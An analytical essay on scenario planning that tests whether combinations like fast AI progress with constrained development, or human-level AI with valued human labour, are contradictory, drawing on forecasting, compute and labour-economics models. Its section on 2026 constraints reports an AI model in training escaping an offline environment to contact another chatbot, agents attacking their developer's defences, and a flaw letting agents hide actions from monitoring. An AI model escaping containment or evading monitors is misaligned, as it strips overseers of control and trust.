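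Readers often react the other way, because details make a story easier to picture. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters to judge the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to judge the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although every future with both events is also a future with the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination seem more probable than the break alone.

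Some measures of possibility match the readers' intuitions more closely. Curry describes a rule from the economist George Shackle, in which the surprise of two events, A and B, happening together is the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B if A has happened. On this rule, a story with ten mildly surprising steps is only mildly surprising. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to whether anything blocks the story, but not to how much money to bet on it.

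Low probability alone is also a poor reason to exclude a joint scenario. The probabilities of 64 scenarios average 1.6%, because together they must add up to 100%. If analysts removed every scenario below 5%, they might have none left. They should add up the probabilities of the scenarios they remove. GO-Science excluded 19 of its original 32 combinations as implausible or incoherent. If each of those 19 had a 1% chance, there would be a 19% chance that the real future was among them.

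### Testing forecasters for coherence

Researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another before anyone knows what will happen. Paleka, Sudhir, Alvarez and colleagues did this for AI systems that answer questions about the future in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They generated sets of related questions, such as whether A will happen, whether B will happen and whether both will. They then tested the answers against rules of probability, including the limits given above on the probability of a combination.

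One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could make from a forecaster without risk. Suppose the forecaster gives fast progress a probability of 0.9, constraint 0.4 and the combination only 0.2, and will buy or sell tickets at those prices, each paying £1 if its claim is true. The trader sells the forecaster tickets on fast progress and constraint for £1.30 in total and buys a ticket on the combination for £0.20, so the trader has £1.10 before any tickets pay out.

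| What happens | Trader pays out | Trader receives | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are true | £2 | £1 | £0.10 |
| Only one is true | £1 | £0 | £0.10 |
| Neither is true | £0 | £0 | £1.10 |

The trader gains at least 10p whatever happens, which is exactly the amount by which 0.2 falls short of the lower limit of 0.3.

Paleka and colleagues found that language models often broke the rules, and that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate on questions whose answers were already known. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probabilities were often inconsistent with one another, and that the errors resembled those people make. Both studies tested models that are now more than two years old, so current models may make larger or smaller errors. Human experts can be incoherent too, and Betz mentions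 a study that found this in climate scientists' beliefs about an Atlantic current.

An analyst who asks people or models for the probability of a joint scenario should therefore also ask for the probability of each hypothesis and compare the answers. The comparison can expose a mistake, but a forecast can pass it and still be wrong. A forecaster who gives fast progress a probability of 0.6, constraint 0.4 and the combination zero satisfies the limits, yet no later evidence could persuade that forecaster that the two can occur together.

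## Fast AI progress with constrained development

*AI Futures* (2024) shows how easily this combination can be wrongly called contradictory. It is an online study dated November 2024, with placeholders for the names of its authors and their institution. It combines six two-valued hypotheses into 64 scenarios for 2025 to 2050 and gives them probabilities. An appendix, *All 64 Scenarios Detailed*, describes one scenario as "High progress leading to constrained development", calls it a "logical inconsistency" and gives it a probability of 0.65%.

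The study is anonymous, has blanks on its title page, and is not an authority on AI. But the team printed its codes next to its descriptions, so we can trace the verdict to the mistakes behind it. More careful analysts could make the same mistakes in ways that are harder to spot.

### A label without a scenario

The code for this scenario is ABBBAB, with one letter for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Letter | Meaning |
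|---|---|---|
| AI progress | A | High |
| Human-level AI | B | Not achieved |
| Employment | B | AI displaces workers |
| Safety | B | Failed |
| Development | A | Spread over many developers |
| Governance | B | Authoritarian |

None of these values is a constraint on development. An authoritarian government might restrict AI, but it might just as easily invest heavily in it. The value closest to "constrained" is low progress, the other value of the first hypothesis. A code has only one letter in each position, so no code can combine high progress with low progress. The 0.65% belongs to a different scenario, which may be unlikely but isn't contradictory, since a contradictory scenario would have a probability of zero.

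The confusion begins with the first hypothesis, whose two values in the chapter *The Six Hypotheses* are accelerating progress and "fundamental barriers" (B). The evidence for barriers includes growing regulatory restrictions, and in the appendix B stands for "Deliberate AI limitation". B thus covers slow progress and two things that might cause it, a technical obstacle and a policy. Strict rules then seem to exclude fast progress before anyone has asked how much they slow AI down. The two values also omit steady progress, which is neither accelerating nor blocked.

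The same confusion affects the probabilities. The team gives slow progress a probability of 8.9%, but gives 27% to a group of futures called Constrained Evolution, which it defines partly by slow progress. Since a combination cannot be more probable than any of its parts, at least one of these figures is wrong. The four scenarios at the core of the group add up to 11.1%, and all the scenarios listed with a B in first place add up to about 21%. None of the 22 causal links between hypotheses in the team's model leads to the progress hypothesis, so the links cannot have raised the 8.9%.

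Without such a link, the 22 listed links also could not produce a loop that the team describes, in which risks lead to regulation, regulation slows progress, and slower progress reduces the risks. The team calls the result "Constrained development". One of the listed links runs from fast progress to greater risk, so the loop can start with fast progress and end in constraint, which is the sequence that the appendix rejects as illogical.

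Other labels don't match their codes either. The team calls AABBAB "AGI with employment complement" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for human-level AI) and rejects it as a "technical contradiction", but the code's third letter means that AI displaces workers. The team describes democratic institutions adapting in the most probable scenario, ABBABB, although its last letter means authoritarian government. Some codes contain an M or a P, which the key doesn't define. The team also reports 1.3 billion calculations as the product of 64 scenarios, 26 years, 5,000 random draws and 4 models. That product is about 33 million, and more simulations would not have exposed the mislabelled scenarios.

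### What "constrained" can mean

The verdict on the combination depends on what the analyst means by "constrained development".

| Meaning of "constrained development" | Can it go with fast progress? |
|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | No, this is a contradiction |
| Laws or company rules restrict what developers do | Yes, with a probability that depends on the rules |
| Developers cannot get more of an input, such as chips | Yes in logic, but a complete freeze makes it improbable at present |
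| One developer holds back while others carry on | Yes, and it has happened |
| Constraints follow a period of fast progress | Yes, because the dates differ |

If "constrained" just means slow, fast progress with constrained development is a contradiction, because progress would be both fast and not fast over the same period. But this contradiction depends only on the definition and involves no facts about laws, chips or companies, so it gives a planner no reason to ignore a future with fast progress and a strict licensing law. The analyst can avoid the problem by treating constraint as a separate hypothesis. Adding this seventh hypothesis to the 64-scenario study would double the total to 128 scenarios, 32 of which would combine fast progress with constraint.

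The team's own phrase, "leading to", suggests a sequence. AI could advance quickly until 2030, cause serious accidents and then face strict limits. Twenty-five years is plenty of time for both the fast progress and the limits.

Rules can also restrict what developers do while their systems' capability scores rise quickly. Suppose a law requires approval for every new model, and approval takes three months. If a developer finishes a model every six months and starts on the next one while waiting for approval, the public still gets a better model every six months, each three months later than it would have without the law.

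The law would slow progress if developers could not continue without the release, for example because they depended on the revenue, or if each approval took longer than the last. A ban on the most productive training methods would also slow progress. To rule out the combination, an analyst therefore needs a bridging premise about such a mechanism and some evidence of how large its effect is.

Even the 64-scenario team doesn't think constraint stops AI from advancing. In its Constrained Evolution future, AI still reaches human level, which the team calls a paradox. Its summary describes this future as a deliberate slowing of AI *deployment*. This is yet another kind of constraint, because a company can train a better model without releasing it to the public.

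### The constraints of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly restricted its own AI development. In August it stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks because of safety risks in its next model, Astra, as Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. It stopped again in September, after a model in training escaped an environment meant to be offline and contacted another company's chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

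One constraint remained after the pauses ended. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI intends to keep the block until it thinks it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In November, with the block in force, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model outperformed Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security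 efforts* (2026).

Capabilities kept rising during the year. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 on it, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch AI's average of 14 since September 2024.

Fast progress and some constraints occurred together, so they do not contradict each other. The events of 2026 are much weaker evidence about what long or strict constraints would do. OpenAI's two pauses lasted a total of 25 days, or 7% of a year. At 15 points a year, even a complete halt of that length would have reduced progress by only about one point. The halts were also partial, since OpenAI's agents spent part of the September pause attacking the company's own defences, and no other company had to stop. GPT-6 Astra came out at the beginning of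 September, so its score cannot reflect the second pause or the block on internet access.

Constraints can also be a response to fast progress, and then the two will tend to appear together even if the constraints slow it down. OpenAI's models, for example, escaped because they had become capable enough to do so, and the company then restricted them.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much a constraint limits AI development, because a company can have a rule that doesn't work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that its agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

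Chinese companies have faced a longer constraint. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Chinese developers have continued to release stronger models. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its newest model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The leading American model had 58. A single score doesn't measure how fast developers are improving, and the controls are far from a complete freeze, because Chinese companies can use chips that they already own, make at home or rent abroad. Their case shows that developers can build strong models with limited access to one input, but not what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

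### A freeze on computing power

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies compute (the computing power used in training), data and algorithmic efficiency as the key drivers of AI's performance so far. Efficiency rises when researchers find a method that achieves the same result with less compute. It could keep growing even if a government froze compute, so we can estimate how much progress would remain.

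Suppose a treaty fixes the largest training run at its present size. Before the treaty, compute grew fivefold each year and efficiency threefold. These figures are in line with estimates that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold. Multiplying the two gives the growth of *effective compute*, which measures a training run by how much compute it would have needed with the old methods:

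- Before the freeze: 5 × 3 = 15 times as much each year
- After the freeze: 1 × 3 = 3 times as much each year

Three is a fifth of fifteen, but progress falls by less than that. Capability scores rise by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, so we should compare the logarithms:

ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.10 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 0.41

Progress continues at about 41% of its former rate. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies a gain of about seven points on the Epoch index for each tripling of effective compute. At seven points a year, the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which took 13 months, would take nearly two and a half years.

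Progress under the freeze would be slow by the definition in the report's opening table, which requires AI to improve at least as quickly as it did from 2024 to 2026. It could count as fast under a different definition. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, so the earlier rate was about eight points a year. Under the freeze, AI would improve almost as quickly as it did in that earlier period, when GPT-4 was developed.

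The result also depends on how fast efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates. In this table, compute grows fivefold a year before the freeze and not at all afterwards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Growth of efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Share of the former rate that remains |
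|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining of small models | 20% |
| 2.5× | Pretraining of the largest models | 36% |
| 3× | Pretraining in general | 41% |
| 3.5× | All stages of training | 44% |
| 10× | All stages of training | 59% |

No row can reach 100%, because progress must slow if compute stops growing and efficiency grows only as fast as before. Keeping up the old pace in the example would require efficiency to grow 15-fold a year instead of threefold.

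### Efficiency that depends on compute

The calculation so far assumes that efficiency would grow just as fast during a freeze. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without improvements from the years up to 2023, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute required by less than a factor of ten.

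They then compared the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with an older kind called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Switching to the transformer therefore saved proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the largest models of 2023. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains in their reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Some of what looked like steady invention therefore came from using the same inventions in ever larger runs, and a freeze would end that part of the growth. As a pessimistic illustration, if a freeze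 ended the whole 88%, progress would fall to 0.12 × 41%, or about 5%, of its former rate.

The true figure is probably higher, because researchers could still invent something as useful as the transformer during a freeze and benefit from it at the existing scale. They might have trouble recognising it, though, because such a method can look unimpressive in small tests, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is tiny by current standards, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

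*GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, warns in discussing effective compute, however, that better methods may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. In that case, a freeze would slow the most advanced systems more than the 41% figure implies, while cheaper copies of older systems continued to spread.

Much also depends on what the treaty freezes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A limit on the size of a training run would not affect most of those experiments, but a limit on the total number of chips would.

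Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled each year, as has research effort, which combines staff and compute. Suppose that staff make up a third of this effort and keep tripling while the number of chips stays the same. Research effort then grows by a factor of 3<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.44, each year. If efficiency growth eventually slows to the same rate, progress falls to ln 1.44 ÷ ln 15, or about 14% of its former rate.

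### Help from AI researchers

The 14% ignores any growth in the help that AI systems give to researchers, which could make up for some of the missing chips. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI can help find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this loop would be strong enough to speed up progress without any growth in staff or compute. In simplified form, their condition is

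r × p × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which efficiency grows for each 1% increase in research effort, p is the proportion by which one extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity, and c is the number of index points gained for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. They put r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so p must be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

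They roughly estimate that p has been 9% since AI agents that write code arrived. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so the loop cannot sustain itself. If staff and compute both stopped growing, progress would start at about 41% of its former rate and gradually fade.

That makes fast progress under a complete freeze unlikely on present evidence. But Cunningham and colleagues find that p has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. Progress could then speed up again during the freeze, unless the shortage of chips for experiments held it back. The acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. An analyst would then have to decide whether "fast AI progress" means progress on those tasks or on everything people do.

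## Human-level AI alongside workers whose labour is still valued

The 64-scenario study also rejected AGI (human-level AI) that complements workers as a "technical contradiction". An argument for that verdict could run like this:

1. AI can do every task that people do.
2. It does each task more cheaply than people.
3. Employers can get as much of it as they want at that price.
4. So nobody has a reason to pay people, and human labour loses its value.

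The definition of AGI is not enough to show that human labour would lose its value. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all tasks that humans can perform, which leaves the price and quantity of those systems open. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of work, and such a recipe can be too expensive to use. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, cites an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

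The second and third premises are therefore bridging premises. The second also depends on the wage, because a person can undercut a machine by accepting lower pay, so the argument is about how low that pay would have to be.

### Two tasks and a shortage of chips

Suppose that in an hour, an AI system running on one rack of chips can check 100 contracts or teach 2 lessons, while a person can check 2 contracts or teach 1 lesson. Customers will pay up to £10 for a checked contract and £40 for a lesson.

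The AI is better at both checking contracts and teaching lessons, but chips are scarce at first, and more contracts are waiting than the systems can check. An hour of a system's time earns £1,000 from contracts and would earn only £80 from lessons. Anyone who wanted an AI lesson would have to outbid the contract customers and pay £500. A person will teach the same lesson for £40, which is more than the £20 they could earn by checking contracts.

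To teach one lesson, the person gives up 2 contract checks, whereas the AI gives up 50. Economists therefore say that the person has a *comparative advantage* in teaching. The example shows that people can still earn money by working even when AI can do every task better.

Now suppose companies build many more systems. Once these have checked all the contracts customers want checked, the owners of spare systems look for other work for them, and the hourly rent of a system falls. A teacher cannot charge more for a lesson than an equally good AI lesson costs, which is half the hourly rent.

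| Hourly rent of an AI system | Cost of an AI lesson | Most a teacher can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £500 | £40 |
| £80 | £40 | £40 |
| £30 | £15 | £15 |
| £4 | £2 | £2 |

The teacher's wage falls once the rent drops below £80. People still have a comparative advantage in teaching in the last row, because the AI would still have to forgo 50 contract checks to teach a lesson. Comparative advantage determines which work people do, but it doesn't guarantee them a particular wage.

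An hour's pay of £2 now buys 50 contract checks at 4p each, instead of 4. But if a loaf of bread still costs £1.50, the teacher must work 45 minutes to buy it, up from about two minutes. Whether workers end up poorer therefore depends on whether the things they need become cheaper along with AI.

The blogger Noah Smith brought comparative advantage into the popular debate. Many readers took his *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) to promise that well-paid work would survive however good AI became. When he reposted it two years later, he explained that he had claimed only that this was possible, a weaker claim that the example supports.

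### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines become able to do the simplest tasks first. In those tasks, one unit of capital (machines, including computers) can replace one unit of labour. Only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

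Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and K/L the amount of capital per worker. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Korinek and Suh calculate wages for such an economy, in which tasks strongly complement one another. If the wage without any automation is 1, it rises to nearly 7 by the time machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, because the remaining human work limits output. It then drops by about 85%, back to 1, by the time machines can do 91%. Wages in this case collapse before AGI arrives, while only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks.

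More capital pushes wages up again, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | When machines can do every task | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never; they take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Bout of automation | Never, but they take over many tasks quickly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
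| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |

Only the last two scenarios include AGI. Wages collapse in both, however much people save, although output in the baseline case later grows by 18% a year. Everyone still has a job, because the model assumes that wages adjust until employers want all the labour on offer. Labour's share of income is then L/(K + L), which is 9% with ten units of capital per worker and approaches zero as capital accumulates.

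If there are always some tasks that machines can't do, wages can keep rising as long as automation is not too fast. With the numbers used in the simulations, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18%, automation outpaces investment, and wages end up stuck at the lower level.

Korinek and Suh also change some of the assumptions. If AI automates research as well, better technology can make wages rise again after the collapse. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual, peaking after about ten years in their simulation. If a society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when AI could do everything. But when they simulate a government that holds back automation to maximise wage growth, the country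 eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work with a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, which might include hospitality and live performance. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually takes part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

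In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Total wages are A × H, and labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). If H is 100 units and Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, but their total wages don't change. High employment and steady pay can therefore coexist with a tiny labour share.

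Restrepo also claims that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a "no-AGI zone", work as people used to and produce more than they were being paid. Individual workers can still lose income. When automation is limited by the development of new algorithms, a worker's pay drops suddenly once AI can do the last task that had made the worker's skill scarce. When it is limited by a shortage of compute, wages change gradually and total wages rise during the transition.

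Restrepo's model is close to Korinek and Suh's, though it sounds more hopeful than the collapse in theirs. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation returns wages to the level they would have had with no automation at all. Restrepo's guarantee uses a similar baseline, an economy with no compute. Neither result rules out a fall in wages below today's level, since today's economy is already partly automated. Thompson and colleagues make this objection to Restrepo and consider the benefit to workers much less certain than he does.

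### Land, energy and the number of AI workers

The no-AGI zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails if the zone has to compete with AI for such resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks the shortage will eventually win. He starts from a standard formula for output in which L is labour, K capital, W land and T the level of technology:

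Y = T × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>, with a + b + c = 1

The wage is what one more worker adds to output, so it is proportional to T × L<sup>a−1</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>. AI that can fully replace people counts as extra labour. Take a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 as an illustration:

- If AI multiplies labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%, since 1,000<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.06.
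- If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls by half, since 1,000<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.5.
- If technology doubles output as well, the wage is back where it started.

Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. In the long run, he expects innovation to approach physical limits while AI workers keep multiplying. In an economy of humans alone, wages below subsistence would cause starvation, and the resulting shortage of workers would push wages back up. AI workers need energy rather than food, so they could keep multiplying at wages too low for any person to live on. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He adds that people might still live well on dividends or welfare payments.

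Compute may also grow more slowly than it must for this argument to hold. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The parallel chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Slower growth would give workers more time before compute became cheap, but it would not make their labour scarce again after that.

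### Work that people want from people

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Whether this contradicts the first premise depends on whether we describe a sprinter's task as covering 100 metres, which a machine can do faster than any sprinter, or as winning a race between human beings, which no machine can do.

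Restrepo expects that enough compute will make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but weaker for sport, where the human being is part of what people pay for. It is harder to say how many people could make a living from work that depends on a human touch. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares these workers to horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

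### Models from 2026

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) show how teams can protect workers from AI that outperforms most of them individually. Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer the reverse. Because a weak skill pulls down the overall score, a specialist working alone scores only 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5.

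"Minimal AGI" in this model matches the average person working alone, which is a weaker standard than equalling human experts at every task. Mixed human teams therefore still outperform it. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but competition from AI lowers the specialists' wage from 4.15 to 2.90. When AI surpasses every person at both tasks but coordinates no better than before, the specialists' wage is 0.39. They keep working because staying at home is worth only 0.25.

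In a variant where staying at home is worth 1, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at the same time as AI systems get better at working together, even though the AI scores only 4 on each task. Employment therefore depends on people's alternatives to work as well as on what AI can do. Imas and colleagues see no big effects on employment in today's labour market, and they see steady or rising demand for experienced managers. These observations don't test the combination, because today's AI cannot do every task.

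Two other models also separate outcomes that the displacement argument treats as one. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI raises the real wage but lowers labour's share of output, because output grows faster than pay. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates a collapse in labour income into lost jobs and lower income from the remaining jobs. This separation requires a further assumption about how tasks make up jobs.

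### Which versions are excluded

| AI can do every task, and ... | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| people do a task that AI cannot do | Contradictory | The definition of AGI |
| people still earn money by working | Compatible | The two-task example, which is a witness |
| nearly everyone has a job | Not excluded | Whether work pays more than people could have without it |
| wages stay above subsistence | Not excluded | Whether AI workers multiply while necessities stay scarce, and whether technology makes up for it |
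| labour keeps a large share of income | Excluded in the long run on Restrepo's assumptions | Compute grows without limit, and no law or custom reserves enough work for people |

The last version can be true for a time, because labour's share stays large until compute far exceeds the amount needed to replace human workers. If compute stopped growing before then, the share could stay large indefinitely.

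In another version that may not last, people check what AI produces. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), human checking stays scarce while the cost of AI's work falls rapidly, so checkers can be well paid. In the same model, the present human-in-the-loop arrangement is unstable. If AI can do every task, it can also check the work, and people would keep these jobs at high pay only if customers, insurers or the law required a human who could be held responsible.

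## Transitional states

An office where people check everything AI produces can exist this year and be gone in five years. An analyst who rules out such a state may mean that it cannot occur, that it cannot last, or that nobody can reach it from the present. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Occurring, lasting and being reachable

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
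|---|---|---|
| It cannot occur | A law requires a licence and does not require one, on the same day | One coherent case |
| It cannot last | An employee reads every line of a growing flood of AI-written code | Something that holds the state in place |
| It cannot be reached from here | A 40 GW data centre opens next month, and nobody has started building it | A series of possible steps that ends there in time |

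A state can fail one of these tests and pass the others. A match cannot stay lit for long, but it can certainly be lit. The future that the Cascade Institute calls Hope would sustain itself, according to the team's scores, but the team is still looking for a way to reach it.

In *Compass Points*, an essay on alternatives to capitalism, Wright (2006) calls an alternative viable if, once in place, it would keep producing the benefits that people wanted from it, and achievable if people could bring it about from present conditions. He puts viability first, since only some viable alternatives are achievable. That order suits someone choosing a long-term goal, but it leaves out states that people can reach but cannot sustain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines both tests in one word, using "feasible" to mean "accessible and stable". A critic who uses the word this way can call a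 state infeasible without saying which test it failed.

A claim that a state cannot be reached should also specify who cannot reach it and by when. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. One person could not pick them all in time, but a fruit-pickers' union could. She also distinguishes what people can do now from what they can become able to do. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can enrol in a class today and become able to speak it later. Similarly, governments that cannot verify an AI treaty this year may be able to fund equipment that would let them verify one in 2030.

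People's beliefs about what they can achieve also affect what they achieve. Wright contrasts social limits with the speed of light, which stays the same whatever anyone believes. If every government is convinced that nobody can verify a treaty, none will pay for verification equipment, and the treaty will remain out of reach.

### Putting dates on the hypotheses

Giving each hypothesis a date can remove an apparent contradiction, as it did for the licences that companies need in 2029 but not in 2026. But the date can be ambiguous. "Strict rules in 2027–2030" might mean that the rules are strict throughout, at some point, or at the end. A combination can be contradictory on one of these readings but not on another.

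Averages cause a similar problem. The report's opening table defines fast progress over the whole period up to 2030. Suppose this requires an average of 15 points a year on the Epoch index, or 60 points in four years. If strict rules hold progress to 5 points in one of those years, the other three must total 55, or about 18 a year. Progress can then be fast over the period but slow in the year of the strict rules, and an analyst who looked only at the total would miss this.

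Dates can also create contradictions. "Someone builds human-level AI" and "hospitals use human-level AI" can both be true. But "the first human-level AI appears in 2031" contradicts "hospitals use human-level AI in 2029", because nobody can use human-level AI before it exists.

Sometimes it takes three dated hypotheses to produce the conflict:

- A licensing law takes effect in 2028.
- A company receives a licence under it in 2029.
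- The law grants licences only to companies that have kept records under it for three years.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, because no company could have three years of records before 2031.

A time window that moves with the calendar needs particular care. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) offers three projections of AI progress over the "next 36 months". Counted from its August 2026 update, that period ends in August 2029. A later edition with the same wording would cover different months, so the two editions' projections could differ without contradicting each other.

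### Rules that apply to a whole sequence

A story can lead to a state that breaks a rule even if every event in it is possible when it happens. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified version of Shell's planning in 1972. A cartel of oil producers may impose an embargo or split, and each event requires only that the cartel is united beforehand. The model also has a rule that an embargo can be in force only under a united cartel, which is broken if the cartel splits during an embargo.

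| Event | Embargo in force? | Cartel | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | United | Kept |
| War breaks out between Israel and Egypt | No | United | Kept |
| The United States resupplies Israel | No | United | Kept |
| The cartel imposes an embargo | Yes | United | Kept |
| The cartel splits | Yes | Divided | Broken |

Checking whether each event is allowed when it occurs does not reveal the problem, because the split is allowed. One remedy would be to forbid a split during an embargo, but the analyst would have to add the same condition to every other event that could divide the cartel. Abdelwahed and colleagues instead write a *trajectory constraint*, which is a condition on the whole sequence:

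always (embargo in force → cartel united)

The program checks this condition after every event and rejects any sequence that breaks it, even for one step.

An embargo under a divided cartel has been called contradictory, but whether it is depends on what "divided" means. In 1973 the Arab producers imposed an embargo while Iran, another member of the cartel, went on selling oil. The analyst could also assume that a split ends the embargo. An embargo followed by a split, which the original model rules out, would then be possible without breaking the rule against embargoes under a divided cartel. The embargo would be a transitional state that ends when the cartel splits.

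### Finding what can be reached

The program, also called Polyscene, looks for sequences of events that start from a stated situation and stay within a *budget*, a maximum number of events. The analyst supplies the possible events, the aims of the people or countries involved, and the *drivers*, the hypotheses whose final values distinguish one scenario from another. The program accepts a sequence only if each action serves the actor's aims, answers someone else's action, or prepares for a step that does either. The events must also form a connected story, change something the organisation cares about by the end, and lead to a different ending from the one the organisation expected. The program returns one sequence for each different ending.

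In the Shell example, the drivers are whether the cartel is united and whether the region is at war. These have four possible endings, and the program finds two of them when limited to three events.

| Ending | Result with at most three events |
|---|---|
| United cartel, war | Found: war, resupply, embargo |
| Divided cartel, peace | Found: split, economic growth |
| Divided cartel, war | Missing, because it takes four events |
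| United cartel, peace | Missing, because it occurs only if nothing happens |

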